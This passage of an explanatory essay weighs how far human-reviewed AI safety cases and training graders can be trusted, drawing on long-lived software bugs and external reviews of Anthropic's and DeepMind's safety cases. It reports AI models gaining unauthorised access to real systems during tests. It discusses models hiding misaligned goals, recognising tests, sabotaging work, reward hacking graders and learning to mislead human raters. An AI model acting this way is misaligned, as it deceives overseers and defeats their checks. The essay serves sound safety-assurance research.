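| Review it for security | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 46% | 68% |

A one-sentence instruction about security made a very large difference. Adding a checklist had no further effect that the researchers could detect, even when they had written it around the flaws in question. One reviewer who did not get the security instruction admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The 3% figure represents one person out of 33, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

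The two experiments seem to differ on how much mentioning security helps. One reason may be that the 2021 warning went only to people who had already failed once, and who were probably less able to find the flaw than the group as a whole. Telling people to look for security problems also doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize one. When participants in the 2022 study were told to look and still missed the weak password method, most of the explanations were that they didn't know enough about it.

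If the 2022 figures for the leaking message held for ten independent reviewers, ten clean reviews by people told to look for security flaws would cut the probability of such a flaw from 50% to about 0.2%. Without that instruction, ten clean reviews would cut it only to 42%. How much confidence years of expert review should give therefore depends on what the experts were looking for. Everyday review seems closer to review without the instruction. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of reviewers' comments concerned potential security flaws.

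Reviewers of security-critical software do look for many kinds of weakness. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and from the programming language PHP. Reviewers raised concerns about 35 of 40 kinds of coding weakness. Programmers may never have introduced the other five, or every reviewer may have overlooked them, and we can't tell which from the comments alone.

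These experiments probably overstate how well human review finds bugs like the one in OpenBSD. Participants reviewed a short piece of code in which each planted flaw was visible, whereas the SACK crash depended on three separate facts about the code, each harmless alone. A 2% chance of finding the bug in one ordinary reading of that file doesn't seem too pessimistic.

### What does a bug's age show?

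Reviewers can only find bugs in code they read. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a competent reviewer examines a function for security, and that a reviewer who does so has a 30% chance of seeing the bug in it. The bug then has a 3% chance of being found each year and a 44% chance of lasting 27 years. It can last that long even though every reviewer is competent, because reviews are rare.

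Vulnerabilities that people find have often been in the code for years. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them (62%) were already present when the period began. Half of those 87 took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer because the data exclude bugs that nobody had found by 2005. The SACK bug is one of those undiscovered bugs. It was introduced in 1998 and remained unknown throughout the study period, although people found ten other vulnerabilities during that time in the directory that holds the kernel's internet code.

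At least 61% of the code in the 2005 version had not changed since the 1998 version, so old code contained reported vulnerabilities roughly in proportion to its share of the program. The old bugs were therefore not a sign that earlier programmers had done worse work.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. On average, a vulnerability was fixed about four years after it was introduced into the code. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL and nearly nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Vulnerabilities lasted longer in projects with older code, but within a single project, the type of error made no clear difference to how long they lasted.

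Vulnerability lifetimes of up to about 5,000 days, which make up 98% of the data, fit an exponential curve well. On the fitted curve, a vulnerability has about a 22% chance of being discovered each year, whether it is one year old or ten. If the old bugs had mostly been the difficult ones, that chance should have dropped with age, because the easy bugs would have been found first. So among bugs that somebody eventually found, long survival seems to reflect luck more than difficulty.

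The curve also gives a rough idea of how surprising a 27-year-old bug is. If vulnerabilities last four years on average, about 1 in 700 would last that long. By November, outside security firms had judged 6,009 of Anthropic's findings to be valid, and if those followed the same curve, about eight would be at least 27 years old by chance. This estimate is rough because most software isn't 27 years old, the curve fits poorly beyond about 14 years, and a bug that is practically impossible for people to find would never have entered the data. Still, a few very old bugs among thousands need no special explanation.

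The average age of the vulnerabilities people fixed rose by about 43 days every year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that the bugs are getting older because the code is, with programmers adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they remove them, than that programmers are adding few new ones and working through a backlog of old ones. Working through a backlog would be good news, but it should also have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential.

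### How many bugs are left?

If bug reports become rarer while people keep looking equally hard, the supply of bugs is probably running out. Ozment and Schechter found such a decline for the vulnerabilities that OpenBSD had from the start, with 58 reports in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. They fitted seven statistical models to the report dates, and only one passed their tests. It implied that people had found 67.6% of these vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40.

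Reports can also become rarer because people lose interest. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of how many people were looking, for how long or how skilfully. Their study was partly a reply to *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla argued that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate is constant, the supply of bugs must be so large that repairs hardly reduce it, and fixing one more barely improves the program. Rescorla looked at four other operating systems and found a declining rate in only one. Ozment and Schechter object that the database Rescorla used didn't reliably record when each vulnerability had first appeared.

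More recent evidence favours the view that the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. But any estimate based on the rate of reports assumes that future searchers will resemble past ones. A new kind of searcher can suddenly make that assumption false, as the AI systems did in 2026.

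Two searches of the same program allow a different kind of estimate, called capture-recapture. Ecologists invented it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 60 bugs and another finds 50, with 30 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's 60, so it seems to find about half of what is there. Its 50 bugs should then be about half the total, which makes the total about 100. Together the teams found 80 different bugs, so about 20 remain.

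If there are another 40 bugs of a kind that neither team can see, the overlap doesn't change and the estimate is still 20, when it should be 60. The estimate can also be far too low even if each team has some chance of finding every bug. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Each team will find about 50 bugs, and about 41 of these will be the same, so together they will find about 59 different bugs. The formula gives a total of 61, so the teams conclude that they have missed two bugs when they have missed 41.

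Overlap between different AI systems' findings is therefore ambiguous. Google and Anthropic each found the EDK II flaw within about four months, which could mean that few such bugs are left, or that this one was easy for any current AI model to find. Estimating how many are left would require complete lists of what two systems found in the same version of the same program, and companies seldom have a reason to produce them. Anthropic starts copies of Mythos on different files, which is sensible for finding bugs but removes the overlap needed for the estimate. Maintainers also regard duplicate reports as a nuisance, although the calculation can't be done without them.

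Seeding known faults removes the need for a second team. The developers plant, say, 40 bugs and ask reviewers to search the program. If the reviewers find 30 of the planted bugs and 60 real ones, their detection probability appears to be 75%, so there were about 80 real bugs and 20 remain. But planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones, because the faults developers think of planting are likely to be ones reviewers think of looking for. If a program had 100 flaws like the negative holiday in the 2021 experiment and was seeded with SQL injections, reviewers would find about 21 of the real flaws and 65% of the planted ones. The developers would conclude that there had been about 33 real flaws and that 12 remained, when the actual number remaining was 79.

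Searching again with a newer model is a more direct test of what an AI search missed. The closest example so far is Firefox, where Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and the newer Mythos found 271 bugs by April. The first search left bugs behind, but it lasted only two weeks. The two counts may also define a bug differently, and nobody has shown that the searches involved equal effort, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a better model and how much from a longer search. A cleaner experiment would run both models on the same old version with the same budget, then run the older model again to see how much repetition alone adds.

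Fuzzing has a longer history of repeated searches, and that history doesn't suggest that one thorough pass is enough. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how a researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel's code for handling USB devices in 2017, and another when the project resumed in 2019. A different team then used a new technique to find more, in versions of Linux that others had "already extensively fuzzed". Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the study's hand-checked data were in this code, and each had lasted more than 13 years.

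Across Linux, the spread of modern fuzzing from about 2016 had no noticeable effect on how long memory errors survived. Fuzzing was still useful, since one fuzzer alone had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, most of which were never entered in the public catalogue that the study relied on. But the finding means that "already fuzzed" describes only a past search with particular tools. "Already searched by AI" should probably be read the same way, at least while models are improving every few months.

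### Ordinary use and deliberate search

Many bugs survive because they almost never cause trouble. In data IBM published in 1984 on faults in its own software, about a third were faults that a single customer would each meet only once in roughly 5,000 years of running the program. Most of the benefit of repairs came from fixing a small number of faults that caused frequent failures and that customers had found early. Because repairs can introduce new errors, a typical customer was better off leaving most faults found late unrepaired until they caused a problem.

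This was good advice for faults that appear by accident. As Rushby explains, software doesn't wear out, and a fault in it causes a failure every time the right circumstances come up. How often they come up is random. A figure such as "once in 5,000 years" therefore depends as much on how the customer uses the program as on the program itself.

An attacker who knows which input triggers a fault can send it on the first day, and again whenever the machine restarts. No well-behaved machine would send the malformed acknowledgement that triggers the SACK bug, so twenty-seven years without a crash were evidence that OpenBSD was reliable in normal traffic, but not evidence about what a hostile message could do.

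Testing has the same limit when it imitates ordinary use. Random tests can measure how often a program fails if the inputs come up exactly as often as they do in real operation. Rushby says this method is practical only for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Aircraft makers may need to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, and Rushby cites a calculation that testing for this could take 114,000 years. Even a test that long would cover only the circumstances that ordinary flights produce.

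Scale slightly narrows the gap between the faults that users hit by accident and those that an attacker can find. If 10,000 customers run a program with a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of use, one of them will hit it about every six months. A fault triggered by one request in a billion will appear about once a day in an AI service that handles a billion requests a day. But scale only helps with faults that ordinary requests can trigger. A company whose customers have used its coding assistant for a year without losing a file has learned a good deal about how it handles ordinary requests, but very little about what it would do with a downloaded document written to make it delete files.

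## Should human-reviewed safety cases be trusted less?

Human-reviewed safety cases should be trusted somewhat less, although the best reasons come from reviews of safety cases and not from old bugs in operating systems. In 2026, outsiders published detailed reviews of two safety cases for leading AI models, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind. The reviewers found weak steps and missing definitions or assumptions in both. Those who reviewed Anthropic's safety case still agreed with its conclusion, which makes it harder to say how much their objections should count.

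### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained why it thought its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk of sabotage. The report has the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read an unredacted copy and rated the claims one by one in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

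Anthropic's top claim was that the model's misaligned actions (those that go against what its developers intend) carry a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen. The model might, for example, put less than full effort into safety research, plant backdoors in code to help a later model, poison a later model's training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company. If each of the eight adds little risk, the total is low, and METR accepted that step. Four general claims then support the argument across all eight:

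1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while safeguards are in place.

| Claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
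|---|---|---|
| Overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |
| 1. Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| 2. Tests found no such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| 3. The model could not hide them | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. The model's abilities are too limited | Significant issues | Yes |

METR also had a "critical" rating for problems serious enough to make it reject a key conclusion, and never used it.

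Claim 2 is that the tests found no problem, and Claim 3 concerns how likely they were to find one if it existed. Claim 2 gives little assurance without Claim 3, because if a model could hide its goals, the tests would find nothing whether or not it had any to hide. METR agreed that the tests had found nothing but was unsure whether they would have found a problem, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. The same tests also supported Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe, so a fault in the tests would weaken all three arguments.

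METR's other main objection was to the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of them had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in a separate document, so someone who read only the risk report would not have known about them.

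The review improved the case. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also noticed a missing assumption, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic had included this assumption in a 2025 report on earlier models, and a reviewer who hadn't seen that report could easily have missed the omission.

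Anthropic tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This correction had the same two effects as fixing an old bug. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments.

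METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The lack of demonstrations is reasonable evidence about the model's limits, since many users try to get as much out of a new model as they can. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence, because a model that sabotages work only when it expects to get away with it is more like an attacker waiting for the right moment than an accidental fault.

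An incident had already happened by then, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, while gathering files for METR.

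This doesn't refute the February case, because the instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, and a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet. But the incident was relevant evidence, and METR couldn't weigh it because Anthropic hadn't found it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known ones again is encouraging, but all four came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would detect a different kind of incident.

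### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's central argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming has two steps. The first is a theory that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The second, which depends on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

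*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, with little contact with DeepMind. Their criticism was more damaging to the first step of the case. In that step, DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that an AI model under similar oversight would need the same skill.

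The reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both happened because somebody could change an important system and the usual controls let the change through, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

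The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so that example is weaker than it looks. But the CrowdStrike example meets the definition, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerns deliberate harm, but a scheming model could still make a damaging change that looks like an honest mistake.

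The reviewers had to supply that definition because DeepMind hadn't given one. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included any tools and memory attached to it. On the second step, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that Gemini lacks these abilities in actual use.

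The reviewers thought DeepMind's safety case was unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, which gave them more to object to than a vaguer case would have. They also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make a release decision or published it only as research. For both reasons, it would be unfair to conclude from their objections that the case is worse than most.

Some of the six had never worked on safety cases before, so the faults they found evidently didn't take decades of experience to see. This fits the earlier evidence that old bugs often survive because few capable people look in the right place.

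### What older industries learned

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air pipe. Design changes dating from about 1969 to 1989 had created the danger.

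BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave regarded it as the best opportunity to catch these flaws. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the people involved generally assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The Nimrod safety case is a closer precedent for AI safety cases than the OpenBSD bug, because its writers had a conclusion in mind before they began.

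Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a general weakness of safety cases. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case adopted this approach.

Safety cases in other industries also contain fallacies. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real ones for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found faulty reasoning in them. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and a bad argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. One fallacy they list is arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence for a hazard as evidence that there is none. That inference is legitimate if a search would probably have found the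 hazard, and METR's doubts about Claim 3 concern whether it would have.

Putting numbers on confidence hasn't solved the problem. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed methods for calculating how confident one should be in a safety argument. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with examples that gave sensible answers, but Graydon and Holloway showed that they could also give implausible ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is. Two of the reviewers of DeepMind's case used a formal method to weigh its evidence. They found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but they didn't find the results useful.

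Defenders of safety cases can reply that these are examples of bad practice. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, call them "risk cases", and have people who know the system write them. Without a safety case, somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly, and others may never see the reasons for that decision.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's fuller answer, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters part of building the case. Authors and reviewers ask what could make each step fail. They resolve each doubt, or assess and openly accept the risk it leaves. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three. In one, they argued that tests of a model's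 behaviour can't justify such an important decision on their own. In another, they argued that people can't keep up with the volume of work an AI system produces.

Assurance 2.0 is a sensible way to counter confirmation bias but a weaker way to deal with latent defects. In practice, "no credible doubt remains" can only mean that every credible doubt anybody has thought of has been resolved. The method probably raises the chance of finding a flaw, but we can't tell from the DeepMind review by how much, because no second team worked without it for comparison.

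### How similar are safety cases and code?

The biggest difference is that no test can show whether a safety case is right. Mythos Preview could check a suspected bug in OpenBSD by running the program to see whether it crashed, but there is no equivalent check for the claim that a model is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals". METR and Anthropic had to work through their disagreements by exchanging messages and reasons, and some remain unsettled. A wrong argument can therefore survive even after somebody has pointed out the flaw, because others may reasonably disagree that it is a flaw.

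Safety cases also have few readers. Anyone can read OpenBSD's source code, but a company decides who sees the evidence behind its safety case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

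These few readers are at least looking for flaws, which made a large difference in the 2022 experiment on code review. A careful review by six people may therefore be worth more than years of casual reading.

It is hard to say how much less to trust human-reviewed safety cases, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. If two teams reviewed the same safety case independently, the overlap between their lists of objections would give a rough estimate of that number. METR and Anthropic's own stress-testing team both reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, but METR saw a draft of the other team's review, so its list wasn't independent. Researchers could also plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers catch, as they have done with code.

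People also have little time to find flaws in a safety case before a new one replaces it. At the discovery rate of about 22% a year from the large study of open-source projects, they would find only about 8% of the flaws in the four months before replacement. The true rate may well be higher, since people read safety cases to find flaws. But replacing the document doesn't necessarily remove the flaws, because authors reuse arguments. For example, the case that Barrett and colleagues drafted for a fictional robot maker builds on DeepMind's scheming case. They did review the defeaters that came with it, whereas the programmers who copied EDK II's faulty length calculation in 2010 did no comparable review.

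Safety cases have some advantages over code. A single bad line can crash an operating system, but a safety case can rest on several layers of protection, so that its conclusion survives if one of them fails. For example, an AI model might use a strategy no human would think of, so that comparing its abilities with a person's understates the risk. Barrett and colleagues note that many of their defeaters, including this one, would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the model's inability to do harm, but matter less in the robot maker's case because it also relies on controls and other safeguards. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail separately.

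Authors can also state their doubts in a safety case, which programmers rarely do in source code. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists its limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also explicitly claims that its list of dangers is complete ("Threat modeling is sufficient"), so that reviewers can challenge the claim directly. Stating doubts leaves fewer latent defects in a case, though someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

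Finally, a safety case need only put a limit on a risk. One surviving bug disproves the claim that a program has no bugs, but one flaw in an AI system doesn't disprove a claim that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000. For very small risks, however, the chance that the argument itself is wrong becomes the main problem:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

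Suppose a safety case has to show that a risk is no more than 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. To keep that contribution within the limit, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be no more than 1%, however low the safety case's own risk estimate is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the same point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) about estimates of the risk of disaster from particle accelerators.

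The reviews described here give little reason to be 99% sure of any safety case for an advanced AI model. They fit better with modest conclusions such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", which is easier to defend than a number but harder to prove wrong. The old bugs don't justify dismissing safety cases, but a claim that a risk has a tiny probability deserves considerably less trust than a claim that the risk is low.

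### Can AI models find the defeaters?

AI models that find bugs might also find gaps in arguments. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving language models claims from the assurance cases of two safety-critical systems and asking for defeaters, or reasons the claims could fail. The models suggested some defeaters that experts already knew and some plausible ones they had not foreseen. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better.

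A good match with the experts' list offers limited reassurance, because it measures how well a model finds problems that people can already find. The new defeaters a model suggests are more valuable, but no machine can discard the wrong ones, so people would have to judge each one, even if there were a thousand. The reviewers of DeepMind's case spent about four person-months on a single paper.

A long list of weak objections could make a safety case look better tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* calls such objections "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect on the argument. A later reviewer, human or AI, could then check the dismissals too. That seems a good place to look for latent defects, because someone took each dismissed objection seriously enough to write it down.

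AI developers already use their models in this way. The August risk report includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, which raises the question of whether a model from the same family is a suitable reviewer. Anthropic also used automated scans to look for incentives to seek power in its training environments. The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, and people did a basic check of those. METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews like this and having people verify the results, so that one model's blind spot or collusion between models is less likely to go unnoticed.

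### How long should a review count?

Reviews of AI safety cases go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes between reviews.

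For the coding assistant, the safety case might lapse whenever the company changes the language model, gives it a new tool or alters the filter on its commands. The company may not always know when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can change without notice. Either the supplier would have to announce changes, or the company using the model would have to keep testing for them.

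Testing on fixed dates is a poor substitute for specifying what would invalidate a safety case. DeepMind tests its models at intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test will stay below the dangerous level too. Reviewers of its safety case on scheming objected that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve the same abilities that the case relies on its models lacking. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

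Outside review can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning loses much of its value if reviewers confirm it 16 weeks later. Closer access might shorten the delay. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

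The bug discoveries suggest that the arrival of a better fault-finder should also trigger a review of safety cases. The OpenBSD code hadn't changed when Mythos Preview found the SACK bug, so a rule that called for review only after changes or incidents would not have prompted that search. When a new AI model finds faults that earlier ones missed, developers could use it to check their current safety cases, the supporting evidence and the objections they have dismissed. They could first test it on old cases with known flaws, such as the February report on Opus 4.6 before METR's corrections, provided that METR's review wasn't in the model's training data.

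## Should the graders used to train AI models be trusted less?

Graders deserve less trust than ordinary code with the same number of errors, because training finds and rewards answers that exploit those errors. The SACK bug in OpenBSD lasted 27 years partly because no normally functioning machine sends the message that triggers it. In training, by contrast, an answer that exploits a grader's error makes similar answers more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model knowing that a grader exists.

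Training therefore resembles an attacker's deliberate search more than a customer's ordinary use, and the search is very large. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments (tasks with their own grader) used in current training at about a million, and mentions one training run with more than 100 million attempts. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD consisted of a thousand attempts. If one attempt in a million fooled a grader, the training run would contain about a hundred such attempts.

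That search also produced bug reports, but when a model learns to exploit a fault in its grader during training, the only visible result is a higher score, which looks like progress.

### What does a 2% error rate do?

Suppose a grader accepts every good answer and 2% of bad ones. These errors matter more when the model rarely solves the task. If the model succeeds in half of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 500 good answers and 10 bad ones, so about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it succeeds in only 1% of them, the grader accepts 10 good answers and about 20 bad ones, so about 66% are wrong.

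| Attempts the model solves | Good answers accepted per 1,000 | Bad answers accepted per 1,000 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

A grader that works well on easy tasks can thus be nearly useless on hard ones, even with the same code. Developers can't avoid hard tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it already solves.

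The effect on later training depends on why the grader accepted the bad answers. In a simplified, hypothetical form of training, the model starts by succeeding on 1% of its attempts. After each round, its mix of good and bad answers matches the mix the grader accepted in that round.

If the grader's mistakes are random, like those of a person who ticks the wrong box 2% of the time, 34% of the model's answers are good after one round. In the second round, the grader again accepts all the good answers but only 2% of the bad ones, which raises the share of good answers to 96%. The third round raises it above 99.9%. The low starting share hardly matters, because in every round a good answer is 50 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one.

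Now suppose the 2% of bad answers that the grader accepts all use one trick, such as printing the result a test expects without doing the calculation, and that this trick works every time. After one round, 34% of the answers are good, as before, and the other 66% use the trick. But the grader now accepts everything, so more training can't separate the two. The model scores 100% although two-thirds of its answers are bad. If genuine attempts sometimes fail and the trick never does, the share of answers that use the trick will keep growing.

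An auditor who checked the grader's decisions before training would have measured a 2% error rate in both cases. The objections that training tolerates noise and that no grader needs to be perfect are right about random errors, but not about errors that a model can learn to cause.

### What happens if training goes on too long?

The classic measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To see a grader go wrong, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and collecting enough human opinions for that is expensive. Gao et al. instead used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones.

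The smaller reward models' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance between the trained model and the one it started as, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the grader's errors reduce that improvement.

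The answers are best at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope of the curve is zero. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. If the formula still holds there, any further training makes the model worse than it was before training, even as its score from the grader improves.

Larger reward models gave better results, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Many developers penalize the model being trained for moving far from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the peak result.

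Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone is an unlikely cause of the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both following a bell curve. Picking answers with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the share of any gain in score that is real is Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the gain is real. Under these assumptions, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Because it did fall in the experiments, either the noise didn't fit the assumptions or training had found systematic errors.

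The "truth" in these experiments was itself a reward model, similar in design to the ones under test, so the experiments could not reveal an error that all of them shared. Later work supports the general shape of the curve better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic curve in d fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the effect of more comparison data. Such a law would help a company decide whether to buy more human ratings.

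In real training nobody has a gold score, so developers can tell that they have passed the peak only if they have another check that the model has not been trained against.

### How good are human raters?

Reward models imitate the judgments of human raters, who can miss bugs that an AI model catches. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data that human raters had rated flawless. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

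Training a model on human ratings can make raters miss more of its errors, which is harder to manage than a steady miss rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more often on a programming task. The models had learned, for instance, to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

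People with more time would probably have done better, and today's models and rating methods are different. But the study points to a difference between grading and code review. When a rater misses a certain kind of error, training can produce more errors of that kind, whereas the SACK bug did not become harder to see each time a reviewer missed it. A detection probability measured before training may therefore be much too high by the end.

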